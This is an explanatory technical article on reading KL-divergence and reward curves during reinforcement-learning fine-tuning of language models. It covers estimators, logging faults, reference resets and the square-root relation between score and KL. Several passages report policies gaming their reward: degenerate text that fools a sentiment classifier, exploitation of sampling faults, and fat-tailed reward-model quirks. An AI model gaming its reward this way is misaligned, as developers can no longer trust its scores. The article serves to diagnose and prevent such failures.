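# KL divergence from the reference policy and reward-score trends as signs of drift during training

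## What do the KL and reward curves show?

Reinforcement learning from feedback trains a language model on judgements of its own answers. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, each response gets a score for its quality, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers use the method to turn a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions, and to train models on mathematics and programming problems. People cannot score responses as fast as training requires, so developers either train a second model, the reward model, to predict which responses people would prefer, or write a program that checks whether an answer is right.

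A training run produces far more text than anyone will read, so engineers track it with curves. The two that matter most here are the responses' average score and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting version.

### One step of training

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. The reference policy is a frozen model, usually a copy of the policy from just before the run, used to measure how much training has changed the policy.

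Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online textbook on the method, describes a loop that comes down to four operations:

1. The software draws a batch of prompts, and the policy writes one or more responses to each.
2. The reward model, or a checking program, gives each response a single number, the score.
3. The software runs the same text through the reference policy to find how probable the reference makes it. From the score it subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy's probability rises above the reference's. The result is the penalised reward.
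4. The optimiser changes the policy's weights a little, so that responses which did better than expected become more probable and those which did worse become less so.

The loop then repeats with the slightly altered policy, often for thousands of batches or more. Each pass can add a point to each curve.

Algorithms differ mainly in how they define "better than expected." PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older of the two common ones, trains a value model to predict the remaining reward at each token, then compares the actual outcome with that prediction. It also clips its updates so that no single one changes the policy drastically. Many small updates can still move the policy far from the reference, because clipping only limits the change from one version of the policy to the next.

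GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does not use a value model. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation, the policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the software subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a checker gives four answers the scores 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct answers count as +1 and the wrong ones as −1. Scores of 11, 11, 10 and 10 would produce the same update. If all four scores are equal, every answer counts as 0 and the scores do not affect the update.

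PPO and GRPO also apply the KL penalty in different places. PPO subtracts it from the reward at each token, while standard GRPO leaves the score unchanged and adds a separate KL term to the loss. The combined objective is much the same, but a GRPO log may not include a curve for the penalised reward.

### The penalised reward

The formula behind step 3 comes from an early paper of the field. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue excerpts from books in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and to summarise articles and forum posts. Labellers saw four candidate texts at a time and picked the best. The reward model learned from at most 60,000 of these choices, whereas the policy went through 2 million responses. For each response the policy's reward was

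R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The policy gives the response with probability π(y|x), and the reference policy gives it with probability ρ(y|x). Beta (β) sets the weight of the penalty. If the policy has made a response 20 times as probable as it was under the reference, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 3. With β at 0.1, the value the team used for news summaries, the response loses 0.3 from its score. A response that has become less probable gets a small bonus instead, because the logarithm is negative. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, so the average penalty is β times the KL divergence.

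Interpreting the reward score also requires knowing its scale. Ziegler and colleagues normalised r to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's outputs, so a score of 2 is two standard deviations above the reference policy's average. Other teams scale their reward models differently or not at all, so the heights of score curves can rarely be compared across projects.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the KL term. First, it acts as an entropy bonus, favouring a policy that spreads its probability over many responses. Second, it keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward model r is valid. A reward model trained only on the reference policy's outputs can't be assumed to be accurate on very different text. Third, in the style tasks, the KL term was part of the task definition, because the labellers judged only style and the team relied on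 the term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Without the KL penalty, a policy trained against an automatic sentiment classifier continued a tender passage about a couple with text that included the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The reference policy had continued the same passage in ordinary English.

KL is part of the training objective as well as a measure of drift, and this affects how to read its curve. For the style tasks, the team adjusted β automatically during training to hold KL near a target of 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text, because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. If KL settles at 10 nats under such a controller, that is mostly evidence that the controller works.

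### KL divergence and the nat

For two distributions over the same set of outcomes, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference is

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / ρ(y) ]

with the sum running over every outcome y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; with base 2 it would be the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

In a toy example, the text so far is "The film was", only three next words are possible, and the reward is +1 for praise and −1 for complaint. The table shows a reference policy and two policies that training might have produced from it.

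| Next word | Reference | Policy A | Policy B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 | +1 |
| long | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| dreadful | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 | −1 |

For policy A, "wonderful" contributes 0.70 × log(0.70/0.40), which is 0.39. "Long" contributes nothing, because its probability is unchanged. "Dreadful" contributes 0.10 × log(0.10/0.40), or −0.14. The total is 0.25 nats.

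The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not strictly a distance, partly because the order matters, although Lambert notes in *Regularization* that people in the field often say "KL distance". Swapping policy A and the reference in the formula changes the total from 0.25 to 0.33. Training uses the order given above, in which the policy's own outputs supply the weights. This order heavily penalizes putting probability where the reference had little. It is lenient when the policy drops words the reference used, since a word the policy has stopped using altogether adds nothing to the sum.

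The formula for R also determines the policy that a perfect optimiser would reach. Ziegler and colleagues give this policy as proportional to ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). This expression multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its score divided by beta, and the results are then rescaled to sum to one. Beta sets how much extra score is needed to offset each additional nat of KL, so a smaller beta allows more movement away from the reference. In the toy case with β = 1, the optimum puts 76% on "wonderful", at a KL of 0.29 nats. Halving β raises these figures to 92% and 0.64 nats.

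A real response has many tokens, and its KL is the sum over their positions. The cheerful continuations from 2019 were 24 tokens long, so a target of 10 nats is about 0.42 nats per token. At that target, the policy gave a typical token it generated about 1.5 times the probability that the reference did, and a typical whole continuation about 22,000 times the probability. Software cannot sum over every possible response, so it has to estimate KL from the ones the policy generated.

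### What a dashboard plots

Hugging Face, a company that publishes open-source machine-learning software, maintains a widely used training library called TRL. The library's *PPO Trainer* documentation lists about twenty logged quantities, four of which correspond directly to the formula.

| Name in the log | What it plots |
|---|---|
| `objective/scores` | mean score from the reward model or environment |
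| `objective/kl` | mean KL divergence between the current policy and the reference policy |
| `objective/non_score_reward` | the KL penalty: beta times the KL summed over the response |
| `objective/rlhf_reward` | the penalised reward: the score minus the penalty |

Two of the logged metrics are easy to misread. `policy/approxkl_avg` measures the change between consecutive versions of the policy, so it can stay tiny while `objective/kl` climbs. The sign of the penalty curve depends on the TRL version. An older edition of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes the curve as the negated penalty, which would make it fall as KL grows.

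Hugging Face calls the penalised reward the ultimate objective of the training and says, "If training works as intended, this metric should keep going up." It is a better guide than the raw score in one respect, because it includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. With TRL's default β of 0.05, suppose the score rises from 3.0 to 3.4 while KL goes from 10 to 30 nats. The penalty grows from 0.5 to 1.5, so the penalised reward falls from 2.5 to 1.9. Someone who watched only the score would think the run was going well. However, a rising penalised reward does not establish that a run is sound, and the experiments on overoptimization and on faulty rewards test that inference.

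Many current runs have no KL curve. TRL's PPO trainer is now in the library's experimental branch, and its GRPO trainer sets β, the KL coefficient, to zero by default. Hugging Face explains that several recent studies found the KL term inessential for GRPO. According to the documented list of metrics, the trainer logs KL only when β is nonzero, so a GRPO run with the default settings reports rewards, response lengths and entropy, but not distance from the reference policy.

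According to Lambert, a KL penalty against a reference policy was still the most popular restraint in training on human preferences as of 2026. In training on checkable problems, however, many teams have turned it off. In *Lecture 10* of his course, Lambert reports that the recipe for the GLM-5 model removes the penalty and that Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use no reference policy. Teams can still log KL without penalizing it, as engineers did in a run on the OLMo-2-7B model, included in the same lecture, where β was zero. Logging KL requires an extra pass of each response through the frozen model, which seems a modest amount of computation for knowing how far a policy has moved from the reference.

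### Distance and direction

Engineers want the curves to answer two questions: how far has the policy moved, and has it moved in the wanted direction?

KL measures only how far the policy has moved from the reference. In the toy example, policy B is policy A with praise and complaint swapped, and both have a KL of 0.25 nats from the reference, so even a perfectly precise KL curve couldn't distinguish them. The curve can show movement larger than any sensible training should cause. Lambert says that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model.

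The direction of the change has to come from the score. Policy A averages +0.6 and policy B −0.6, so the score separates them here, because the reward favors the word people want. If the reward had the wrong sign, as a bug once caused for Ziegler and colleagues, policy B would score +0.6 at 0.25 nats, the same score and KL that policy A had under the correct reward.

Guidance for practitioners often omits this condition. AWS's *Monitoring RFT training*, a guide for customers who fine-tune models by reinforcement learning, defines the average reward score as "Overall quality of model responses (should increase over time)". This holds only if the reward measures quality. The guide recommends comparing rewards on the training prompts with rewards on a separate validation set, using separate evaluation jobs because the service does not support validation data during training. The comparison shows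 whether a policy has become good only at the training prompts, but it cannot detect a wrong reward if the same reward function scores both sets.

A reward can also be accurate at the start of a run and wrong later, even without a bug. The second of the 2019 reasons for the KL term addresses this problem. The reward model was trained on text from the reference policy, and each training step moves the policy's text further from that. A rising score may therefore be good evidence of better responses early in the run but very weak evidence later, and neither curve shows when that changes.

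## How is the KL number computed, and when is the reading itself wrong?

Training software estimates KL from the probabilities that the policy and the reference gave to each token in the policy's latest responses. Computing it exactly by summing over all possible responses is impractical because, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible responses of just ten tokens. The estimate is noisy even when everything works, and several common faults make it wrong.

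### The three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post by the lead author of PPO, compared three ways to make the estimate. For a sampled token, let r be the reference's probability divided by the policy's. Then:

- k1 = −log r
- k2 = ½ (log r)²
- k3 = (r − 1) − log r

k1 is the log ratio from the definition of KL, so its average is exactly right. Individual values are often negative, because the policy sometimes draws a token that the reference rated higher. k2 squares the log ratio, which removes the negative values but shifts the average. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. The extra term averages zero over the policy's own samples, so k3 is still right on average, and it tends to be high when k1 is low, which cancels much of the noise. k3 can't be negative, because log r never exceeds r − 1.

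Suppose the policy gives two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference gives each 0.5. The true KL is 0.193 nats.

| Estimator | Value if the policy draws word 1 (80%) | Value if it draws word 2 (20%) | Average | Unbiased? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | yes |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | no |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | yes |

A single k1 value here has a standard deviation of 0.55, nearly three times the KL. For k3 it is 0.20, so k1 needs about eight times as many samples for the same precision. The difference in precision is largest when the policy has barely moved from the reference. Schulman compared two normal distributions with a true KL of 0.005 and found that the standard deviation was 20 times the KL for k1 and 1.4 times for k3. At a true KL of 0.5, it was 2 times the KL for k1 and 1.7 times for k3. The k2 estimate was 25% too high at that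 KL.

Schulman concluded that k3 looked strictly better than k2, since it is unbiased and no noisier. Its advantage over k1 is less certain on real text, which can have heavier tails than the bell curves he used. If the policy samples a token that it gave a probability of 0.001 and the reference gave 0.1, k1 is −4.6 and k3 is 94, so one such token can cause a spike in a k3 curve.

TRL's GRPO trainer uses k3, while its PPO trainer uses k1 by default and offers k3. A PPO curve that dips slightly below zero in the first few steps is therefore probably noise. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proposes a less noisy method. It still samples the text, but computes the KL at each position over the whole vocabulary, not just the sampled token. This takes more computation per token and needs probabilities for the whole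 vocabulary, while logging code usually keeps only those of the sampled tokens.

### Per response or per token

The KL of a whole response (sequence KL) is the expected sum of the KL values at its token positions, so it depends on length. At 0.02 nats per token, sequence KL rises from 4 nats to 20 when training lengthens responses from 200 tokens to 1,000. Per-token KL stays flat if training changes nothing else about how the policy picks tokens.

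The per-token KL can also fall while the sequence KL barely changes. If the policy learns to begin each answer by copying the question, and the reference would copy it just as readily once it had started, the extra tokens add almost nothing to the sequence KL but lower the per-token average. Adding 800 such tokens to the 200-token response reduces the per-token figure from 0.02 to 0.004, although the policy is no closer to the reference. Plotting response length next to KL is enough to identify most of these cases.

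TRL's PPO penalty sums KL over the response, while the GRPO loss averages it over tokens, so the two trainers' KL numbers can differ by a factor of several hundred for the same policy. A per-token average can also be computed in two ways. If a 100-token response averages 0.1 nats per token and a 900-token response averages 0.01, the mean of the two averages is 0.055, but the mean over all 1,000 tokens is 0.019.

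### Three quantities called KL

A dashboard may show up to three curves with "KL" in their names. TRL's PPO log has two of these, and Hugging Face warns users not to confuse them.

| Distributions compared | What the curve measures | How it behaves in a working run |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and reference | drift since the reference was frozen | starts at zero, then usually grows |
| New and old policy | size of the latest update | stays small throughout |
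| Training engine and sampling engine | numerical disagreement between two programs | small, but rarely zero |

The new–old curve measures how stale the sampled responses are. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a guide to reproducing published methods in TRL, describes one use from the DeepSeek-V3.2 technical report. The trainer ignores a response that scored below its group's average if the new policy has moved too far from the one that generated it. Hugging Face suggests a threshold of 0.5 nats per token. At 1 nat per token, the old policy was on average about 2.7 times as likely as the new one to produce each token.

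The engine curve exists because most teams use one program to generate responses quickly (often vLLM or SGLang) and another to compute updates (FSDP or Megatron). Both load the same weights, but they round and add numbers differently. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two programs' token probabilities for the same copy of Qwen3-8B. At some positions, the most probable token differed between the two programs.

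*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that the KL between the engines stayed above zero throughout a run on grade-school maths problems. When both engines used arithmetic that matched bit for bit, the KL was exactly zero, and the run learned faster and reached higher rewards. A nonzero engine KL is therefore a real fault, but it does not measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the numerical part of the gap stays roughly fixed during training, while the part due to stale weights grows with the size of the update, so a rising engine KL suggests that the sampler is running on old weights.

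The engine gap can also affect the policy–reference curve. If the software takes the policy's probabilities from the sampling engine and the reference's from the training engine, the difference between the engines is counted as drift.

### The reading at step 0

Before the first update, the policy and the reference should be the same model, so r is 1 and all three estimators give zero for every token, with no sampling noise. A reading clearly above zero at step 0 means the software is comparing two different models or running the same model in two different ways.

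A large KL at step 0 usually means that the reference checkpoint is wrong, for instance the base model instead of the instruction-tuned model from which the run starts. The KL curve then starts high and stays roughly flat, or may even fall at first as the penalty pulls the policy toward the wrong model. TRL reduces this risk by using a copy of the policy as the reference if the user supplies none. A small KL at step 0 is more likely to come from numerical precision or differences between the generation and training engines.

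KL should start at a nonzero value only when a run resumes from a checkpoint and keeps its original reference. It should then continue from its value at that checkpoint. If KL starts at zero in a resumed run, the script has probably loaded the checkpoint as the reference.

### Sampling and padding faults

The estimators work only if the software draws tokens from the distribution whose probabilities it records. Decoding settings often break this condition. Top-k sampling allows only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If the software still records probabilities from the full distribution, the average leaves out tokens that should count.

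Suppose the policy gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The true KL is 0.31 nats. If the sampler always takes the word the policy finds more likely, k1 is log(0.6/0.9), or −0.41, every time, and a bigger batch won't correct it. True KL is never negative, so a k1 curve that stays below zero is a reliable sign of a fault.

The fault also corrupts training, because a negative KL turns the penalty into a bonus. Over 50 tokens, −0.41 per token totals about −20 nats, which at a β of 0.05 adds about one point to the penalised reward. The policy can gain that point by spreading probability over words that the sampler will never choose. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warns that this may be much easier for a policy to learn than the actual task. It lists top-k sampling and minimum-length settings as typical causes; the latter forbid the end-of-text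 token until a response is long enough.

k3 hides the same fault. In the example above it reads 0.09, a perfectly plausible number and less than a third of the true value. In the reference page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, PyTorch's developers point out that k3 computed on tokens from any other source is still nonnegative but no longer estimates KL in either direction. The error can also run the other way. In the earlier example, where the policy gave 0.8 and 0.2 and the reference 0.5 each, a sampler that always took the likelier word would make k1 read 0.47 instead of 0.193.

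The step-0 check cannot detect any of this, because two identical models assign every token the same probability, however the sampler chose it. The FAQ's remedy is to sample from the full distribution during training, with top-k, top-p and minimum length switched off. Alternatively, the sampler can report the probabilities it actually sampled from, as *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* recommends. The reference's probabilities then need the same adjustment, or the two sets still won't be comparable.

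Padding causes subtler errors. Software processes responses in batches and fills the shorter ones up to a common length with dummy tokens, which the KL calculation must ignore. If it counts them as tokens with zero KL, a 50-token response in a batch padded to 200 shows a quarter of its true per-token KL. If it scores them as real text, they add arbitrary amounts to the KL. In both cases, a sign of the error is that the KL curve moves with the length of the longest response in the batch. The FAQ recommends using the end-of-text token as padding, since most models have no padding token. That is sensible, but code that then ignores every end-of-text token also drops the real one at the end of the response, so the KL leaves out any change in the policy's tendency to stop.

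### When the reference moves

A KL curve that falls to zero mid-run usually means that the software has replaced the reference with the current policy, which many teams do on purpose. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), on long training runs at NVIDIA, explains that the KL term can dominate the loss until the policy hardly changes. The team therefore periodically replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy and reset the optimiser's state. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar refresh at fixed intervals while training models to reason more briefly. This is meant to prevent any single large change to the policy, since a policy that shortens its answers too fast can lose its ability to reason.

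After a reset, the chart no longer shows how far the policy is from the original model, and adding up the peaks doesn't recover that distance. In the toy example of film reviews, a perfect optimiser with β = 1 moves the policy 0.29 nats from the reference. If the reference is then reset and the optimiser runs again, the second peak is 0.10 nats. The peaks add up to 0.39 nats, but the policy is now 0.64 nats from the original model.

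Under the optimum formula, each round multiplies the current reference by exp(r/β), where r is the score. After i rounds, the policy is the original reference times exp(i·r/β), rescaled, which is the optimum for a penalty of β/i against the original reference. Resetting the reference at constant β therefore in effect weakens the penalty steadily, even though the rise in KL between resets may look modest.

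*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resetting the reference with keeping the original reference and dividing β by i on a schedule. The schedule did better than a fixed β but worse than resets. The paper's explanation is that resets hold the policy close to the good region found in the previous round. There are decent reasons to reset, then, and a team that does so can still easily track drift from the original model by keeping that model and logging a second KL against it, without adding that KL to the penalty.

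### A correct reading with the wrong penalty behind it

The KL value on the chart can be accurate even when the penalty's gradient is not the gradient of the KL. This happens when developers put a KL estimator in the loss and differentiate it, as GRPO does, instead of subtracting it from the reward as a constant.

Changing the policy's weights alters average KL by changing both the value computed for each sampled token and how often the policy samples that token. Differentiating the estimate captures only the change in value. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out how this affects each estimator.

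In the two-word example with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the true KL rises at a rate of 1.39 nats per unit of probability moved to word 1. Differentiating k1 gives 1.25 when the policy draws word 1 and −5 when it draws word 2, and the weighted average, 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 5, is zero. A k1 penalty in the loss therefore has an average gradient of zero at any β and only adds noise. Differentiating k2 gives the correct average, 1.39, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL. For k3 the average is 1.88, which is the slope of the KL with policy and reference swapped.

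In a whole response, each token also changes the context for every later token. Tang and Munos show that a loss built position by position misses this effect, whichever estimator it uses.

How much this matters depends on how far the policy moves. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on maths problems with a β of 0.001, using k3 in the loss gave about the same score at the same KL as using the correct gradient. They suspect that the policy stayed so close to the reference that the two directions of KL barely differed. They then trained the small model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that it initially differed from greatly. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL, while using k3 in the loss reduced it only a little.

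Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both positions, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition maths.

| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | correct | stable |
| k1 in the loss | zero | unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | biased | partial or complete collapse at every β |
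| k3 in the loss | biased | stable |

Of the two stable options, k1 in the reward did better. With β at 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on maths and 19% on physics, chemistry and biology questions outside the training material. For Llama, it was 16% on maths and 4% on the science questions. Shah and colleagues could not explain the advantage from the measurements they took, so it is too early to credit all of it to the unbiased gradient. The results also don't show that a run needs a penalty. A larger β lowered accuracy, and in a further test on code reasoning the run without any KL term did best. But when the responses came from policies several updates old, runs that were unstable without a penalty became stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss.

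TRL has since changed its GRPO code so that, when β is above zero, it multiplies k3 by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the policy that generated the text. Hugging Face takes this correction from the DeepSeek-V3.2 report. Shah and colleagues note that this kind of weighting gives the right gradient for per-token KL but not for sequence KL. Someone reading an older run can test the penalty by repeating a short stretch with a much larger β. If the KL curve climbs just as fast, the penalty isn't working.

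### Runs with no reference KL

None of these checks is possible if the software doesn't compute the KL. TRL's GRPO default is β = 0. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* gives the same default and explains that the library then never loads a reference model, which saves memory and time. Swift, another training library, also logs KL only if β is nonzero. Shah and colleagues found that Prime-RL, which they used for their asynchronous runs, seemed to have removed its KL loss term.

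Published recipes differ on whether to apply a KL penalty. In the settings that Hugging Face lists for reproducing them, β is zero for DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO, three widely used variants of GRPO. It is 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1 and for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained jointly on volunteers' computers. A small nonzero β still produces a KL curve, even where the penalty has little effect.

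Runs without a reference KL may still log the new–old curve and the engine curve, but a flat line in either does not show that the policy has stayed close to the original model. If a library logs the reference KL only when the penalty is on, setting β to a negligible value such as 0.000001 should restore the curve, though the run then has to load the original model as well. A team that has saved its checkpoints can also measure the drift afterwards by sampling responses from each checkpoint and computing their log-probabilities under both that checkpoint and the original model.

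## How do the score, the KL and their ratio move in a sound run?

In a sound run, the score rises quickly at first and then more slowly, while KL keeps rising for longer. The score gained per nat of KL therefore falls, and an engineer who treats this as a fault will stop good runs. How fast it should fall depends mainly on how much the scores of the reference policy's own responses vary, and can be calculated exactly for one simple case.

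### The best policy for a fixed beta

For a fixed beta, the penalised reward is highest for the policy π ∝ ρ × exp(r/β).

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponential of the score as the evidence. Training then amounts to moving the policy towards this target. The difference between the penalised reward and its maximum is always beta times the KL between the current policy and the target, so the penalised reward levels off as a run converges.

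Now suppose that, for a given prompt, the scores of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Multiplying that bell curve by exp(r/β) produces another bell curve of the same width, shifted upwards by σ²/β:

exp(−(r − μ)²/2σ²) × exp(r/β) ∝ exp(−(r − μ − σ²/β)²/2σ²)

The score gain is therefore σ²/β. The KL between two normal distributions of equal width is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ², which here comes to σ²/(2β²). This is also the KL between the two policies, because the best policy reweights responses by their scores and nothing else. Eliminating β gives

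score gain = σ × √(2 × KL)

The table works this out for σ = 1.

| Beta | Score gain | KL (nats) | Average gain per nat | Marginal gain per nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.125 | 8 | 32 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Each doubling of the gain costs four times the KL. From the first row to the last, the average gain per nat drops by three quarters, although the reward is correct and the optimiser perfect. (Nothing in the derivation requires high scores to go with good answers, so a reward with the wrong sign would give the same table.)

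The σ in the formula is the standard deviation of scores among responses to the same prompt. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward to a variance of 1 over all prompts and responses, and some of that variance came from differences between prompts, which the policy can't change. If half the variance did, σ would be 0.71, and the gain at 8 nats would be 2.8 instead of 4. For rewards that depend mostly on the prompt, Hugging Face suggests subtracting the score of the prompt alone.

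The same formula for the best policy applies when a checking program gives scores of 0 or 1, though the normal case doesn't. Take a problem that the reference policy solves 25% of the time. With β at 0.5, the best policy solves it 71% of the time at a KL of 0.47 nats. With β at 0.25, it solves it 95% of the time at 1.12 nats. Solving it every time takes log 4, or 1.39 nats, and more KL than that doesn't raise the score.

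### Average and marginal gain per nat

The marginal gain in the table equals β in every row, and this holds for any distribution of scores. The best policy maximises the score minus β times KL. If the score rose by more than β points per extra nat at that policy, moving further from the reference would increase the penalised reward, and if it rose by less, moving back would. The marginal gain must therefore be exactly β. When scores are normally distributed, the average gain per nat is twice the marginal gain, so the penalty is half the gain in score. At β = 0.25, for example, the score gains 4 points and the penalty is 2.

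This makes the slope of score against KL more useful than the plain ratio, because the slope can be compared with a known value. Within one run at fixed β, the penalised reward rises as long as the score gains more than β points for each additional nat of KL. If KL keeps climbing after the slope drops below β, the penalised reward falls, which should not last long if the optimiser is working. Likely causes are a learning rate that is too high or a penalty that doesn't reach the gradient. Between two finished runs, the change in score divided by the change in KL should lie between their β values. For the last two rows of the table, it is 4/24, or 0.17, which lies between 0.125 and 0.25.

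The plain ratio of score gain to KL has no such benchmark. At step 0 it is zero divided by zero. Just afterwards, the KL estimate is mostly noise and may even be negative, so the ratio can take almost any value. Even without noise, the ratio would normally grow without limit as KL approached zero, because the gain shrinks only in proportion to the square root of KL.

The ratio also depends on the scale of the reward, so doubling every score doubles it. If the dashboard divides the raw score by KL, instead of the gain since step 0, the ratio depends on the score's zero point too. For example, a score that has risen from 3 to 4 at 4 nats gives 1 point per nat, but subtracting 10 from every score changes this to −1.5 without affecting training. The slope depends on the scale but not the zero point. Because beta also depends on the scale, engineers can compare the slope divided by beta across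 projects.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example of how beta depends on the reward. The team passed the reward through a log-sigmoid function, which flattens out at high scores. They needed a smaller beta to reach the same KL as with the raw reward, because a further increase in KL adds little reward once the transformed reward has levelled off. A beta copied from another project may therefore be far too high or too low.

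### The square-root relation during training

The formula describes where a run should end. In an idealised run, each update multiplies every response's probability by the exponential of a small multiple of its penalised reward. The policy then passes through the same distributions that steadily lowering beta would produce, so a single run traces the whole square-root curve.

In a sound run, the score normally rises linearly with training steps at first, while KL curves upwards. Both flatten later. When the score has made half of its eventual gain, KL has reached only a quarter of its final value. Real optimisers follow this pattern only roughly, because they clip updates and estimate everything from samples, but a run in which KL rises sharply while the score stays flat doesn't fit it.

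The best-known measurement is by Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They trained chat models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and plotted the score against the square root of KL. The curves were close to straight lines, and were roughly parallel for models trained and evaluated with the same reward models. The team suggested using the slope from a small model to predict how a larger one would do.

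Their explanation doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed. KL starts at zero, its minimum, so a small policy change of size δ raises it in proportion to δ². The score is generally not at a maximum there, so it changes in proportion to δ. Doubling the change therefore doubles the score gain and quadruples KL. The argument holds only for small changes, and the team took the straight lines as a sign that most of their training stayed within that range.

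The KL penalty had little effect on these runs. Bai and colleagues set beta to 0.001 and typically saw KL below 100 nats, so the penalty took less than 0.1 points off the score. On their scale, a response that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, while a lead of 0.1 points gives only 52%. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary. In the normal case with σ = 1, the optimum for that beta is at 500,000 nats, so these runs must have stopped far short of it. The lines were less tidy for small models, whose training was less stable, and the team stopped some runs early.

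Bai and colleagues guessed that the straight line might be an upper limit on the score at each KL. Mroueh (2024) proved a version of this in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. If the reference policy's scores have tails no fatter than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy can gain more than σ√(2 × KL), whatever algorithm produced it. Engineers can use this limit to check whether their measurements are plausible. For example, a gain of 5 standard deviations at 2 nats exceeds the limit of 2, so either the scores have fatter tails or one of the two measurements is wrong.

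The reward model's scores may have fat tails. Suppose one response in a million from the reference policy scores 1,000 because of a quirk in the reward model. A policy that produces it 1% of the time raises its mean score by 10 points with a KL of 0.08 nats, whereas normally distributed scores with σ = 1 would allow a gain of 0.4 at the same KL. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) finds that limiting KL guarantees a good outcome when the reward's errors are independent and light-tailed, but not when they are heavy-tailed. A sharp rise in score with little change in KL is therefore a reason to read the top-scoring responses.

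A team can also measure a baseline without training anything. In best-of-n sampling, the reference policy writes n responses and the software keeps the one with the highest score. Mroueh shows that, under fairly mild conditions, the KL of this procedure is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16 this bound is 1.84 nats, and with normal scores the expected gain is 1.77σ, close to the limit of 1.92σ. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that PPO uses much more KL than best-of-n. A PPO run somewhat below the best-of-n curve is therefore normal, presumably because some of its KL goes into changes that the score doesn't reward.

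### Published runs

In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues used a known sentiment classifier as the reward, so they could compare trained policies with the best possible ones. They estimated the best score at each KL by drawing many continuations from the reference policy, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million training continuations, the policies still scored well below this optimum, and longer training closed most of the gap. A run that scores below the optimum for its KL may therefore just need more training. At larger KL values, the score kept rising and the text became less natural, but the comparison was no longer practical because the number of samples it needs grows roughly exponentially with KL.

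More recent papers often publish both curves, though usually as separate charts against training steps. *Less Redundancy* (2025) trained a vision-language model for walking assistance with GRPO. KL fluctuated early and then stabilised, while the total reward and its four components (accuracy, fluency, simplicity and keywords) improved steadily.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared PPO with a new algorithm on summarisation and dialogue, using several KL penalty weights. It plotted final score against final KL on held-out prompts, as the square-root relation requires. Some runs with higher KL ended with lower scores, which the paper attributes to statistical noise in training. Two finished runs are therefore a weak basis for estimating a slope, and a team that wants to compare the slope with beta should repeat each setting with several random seeds.

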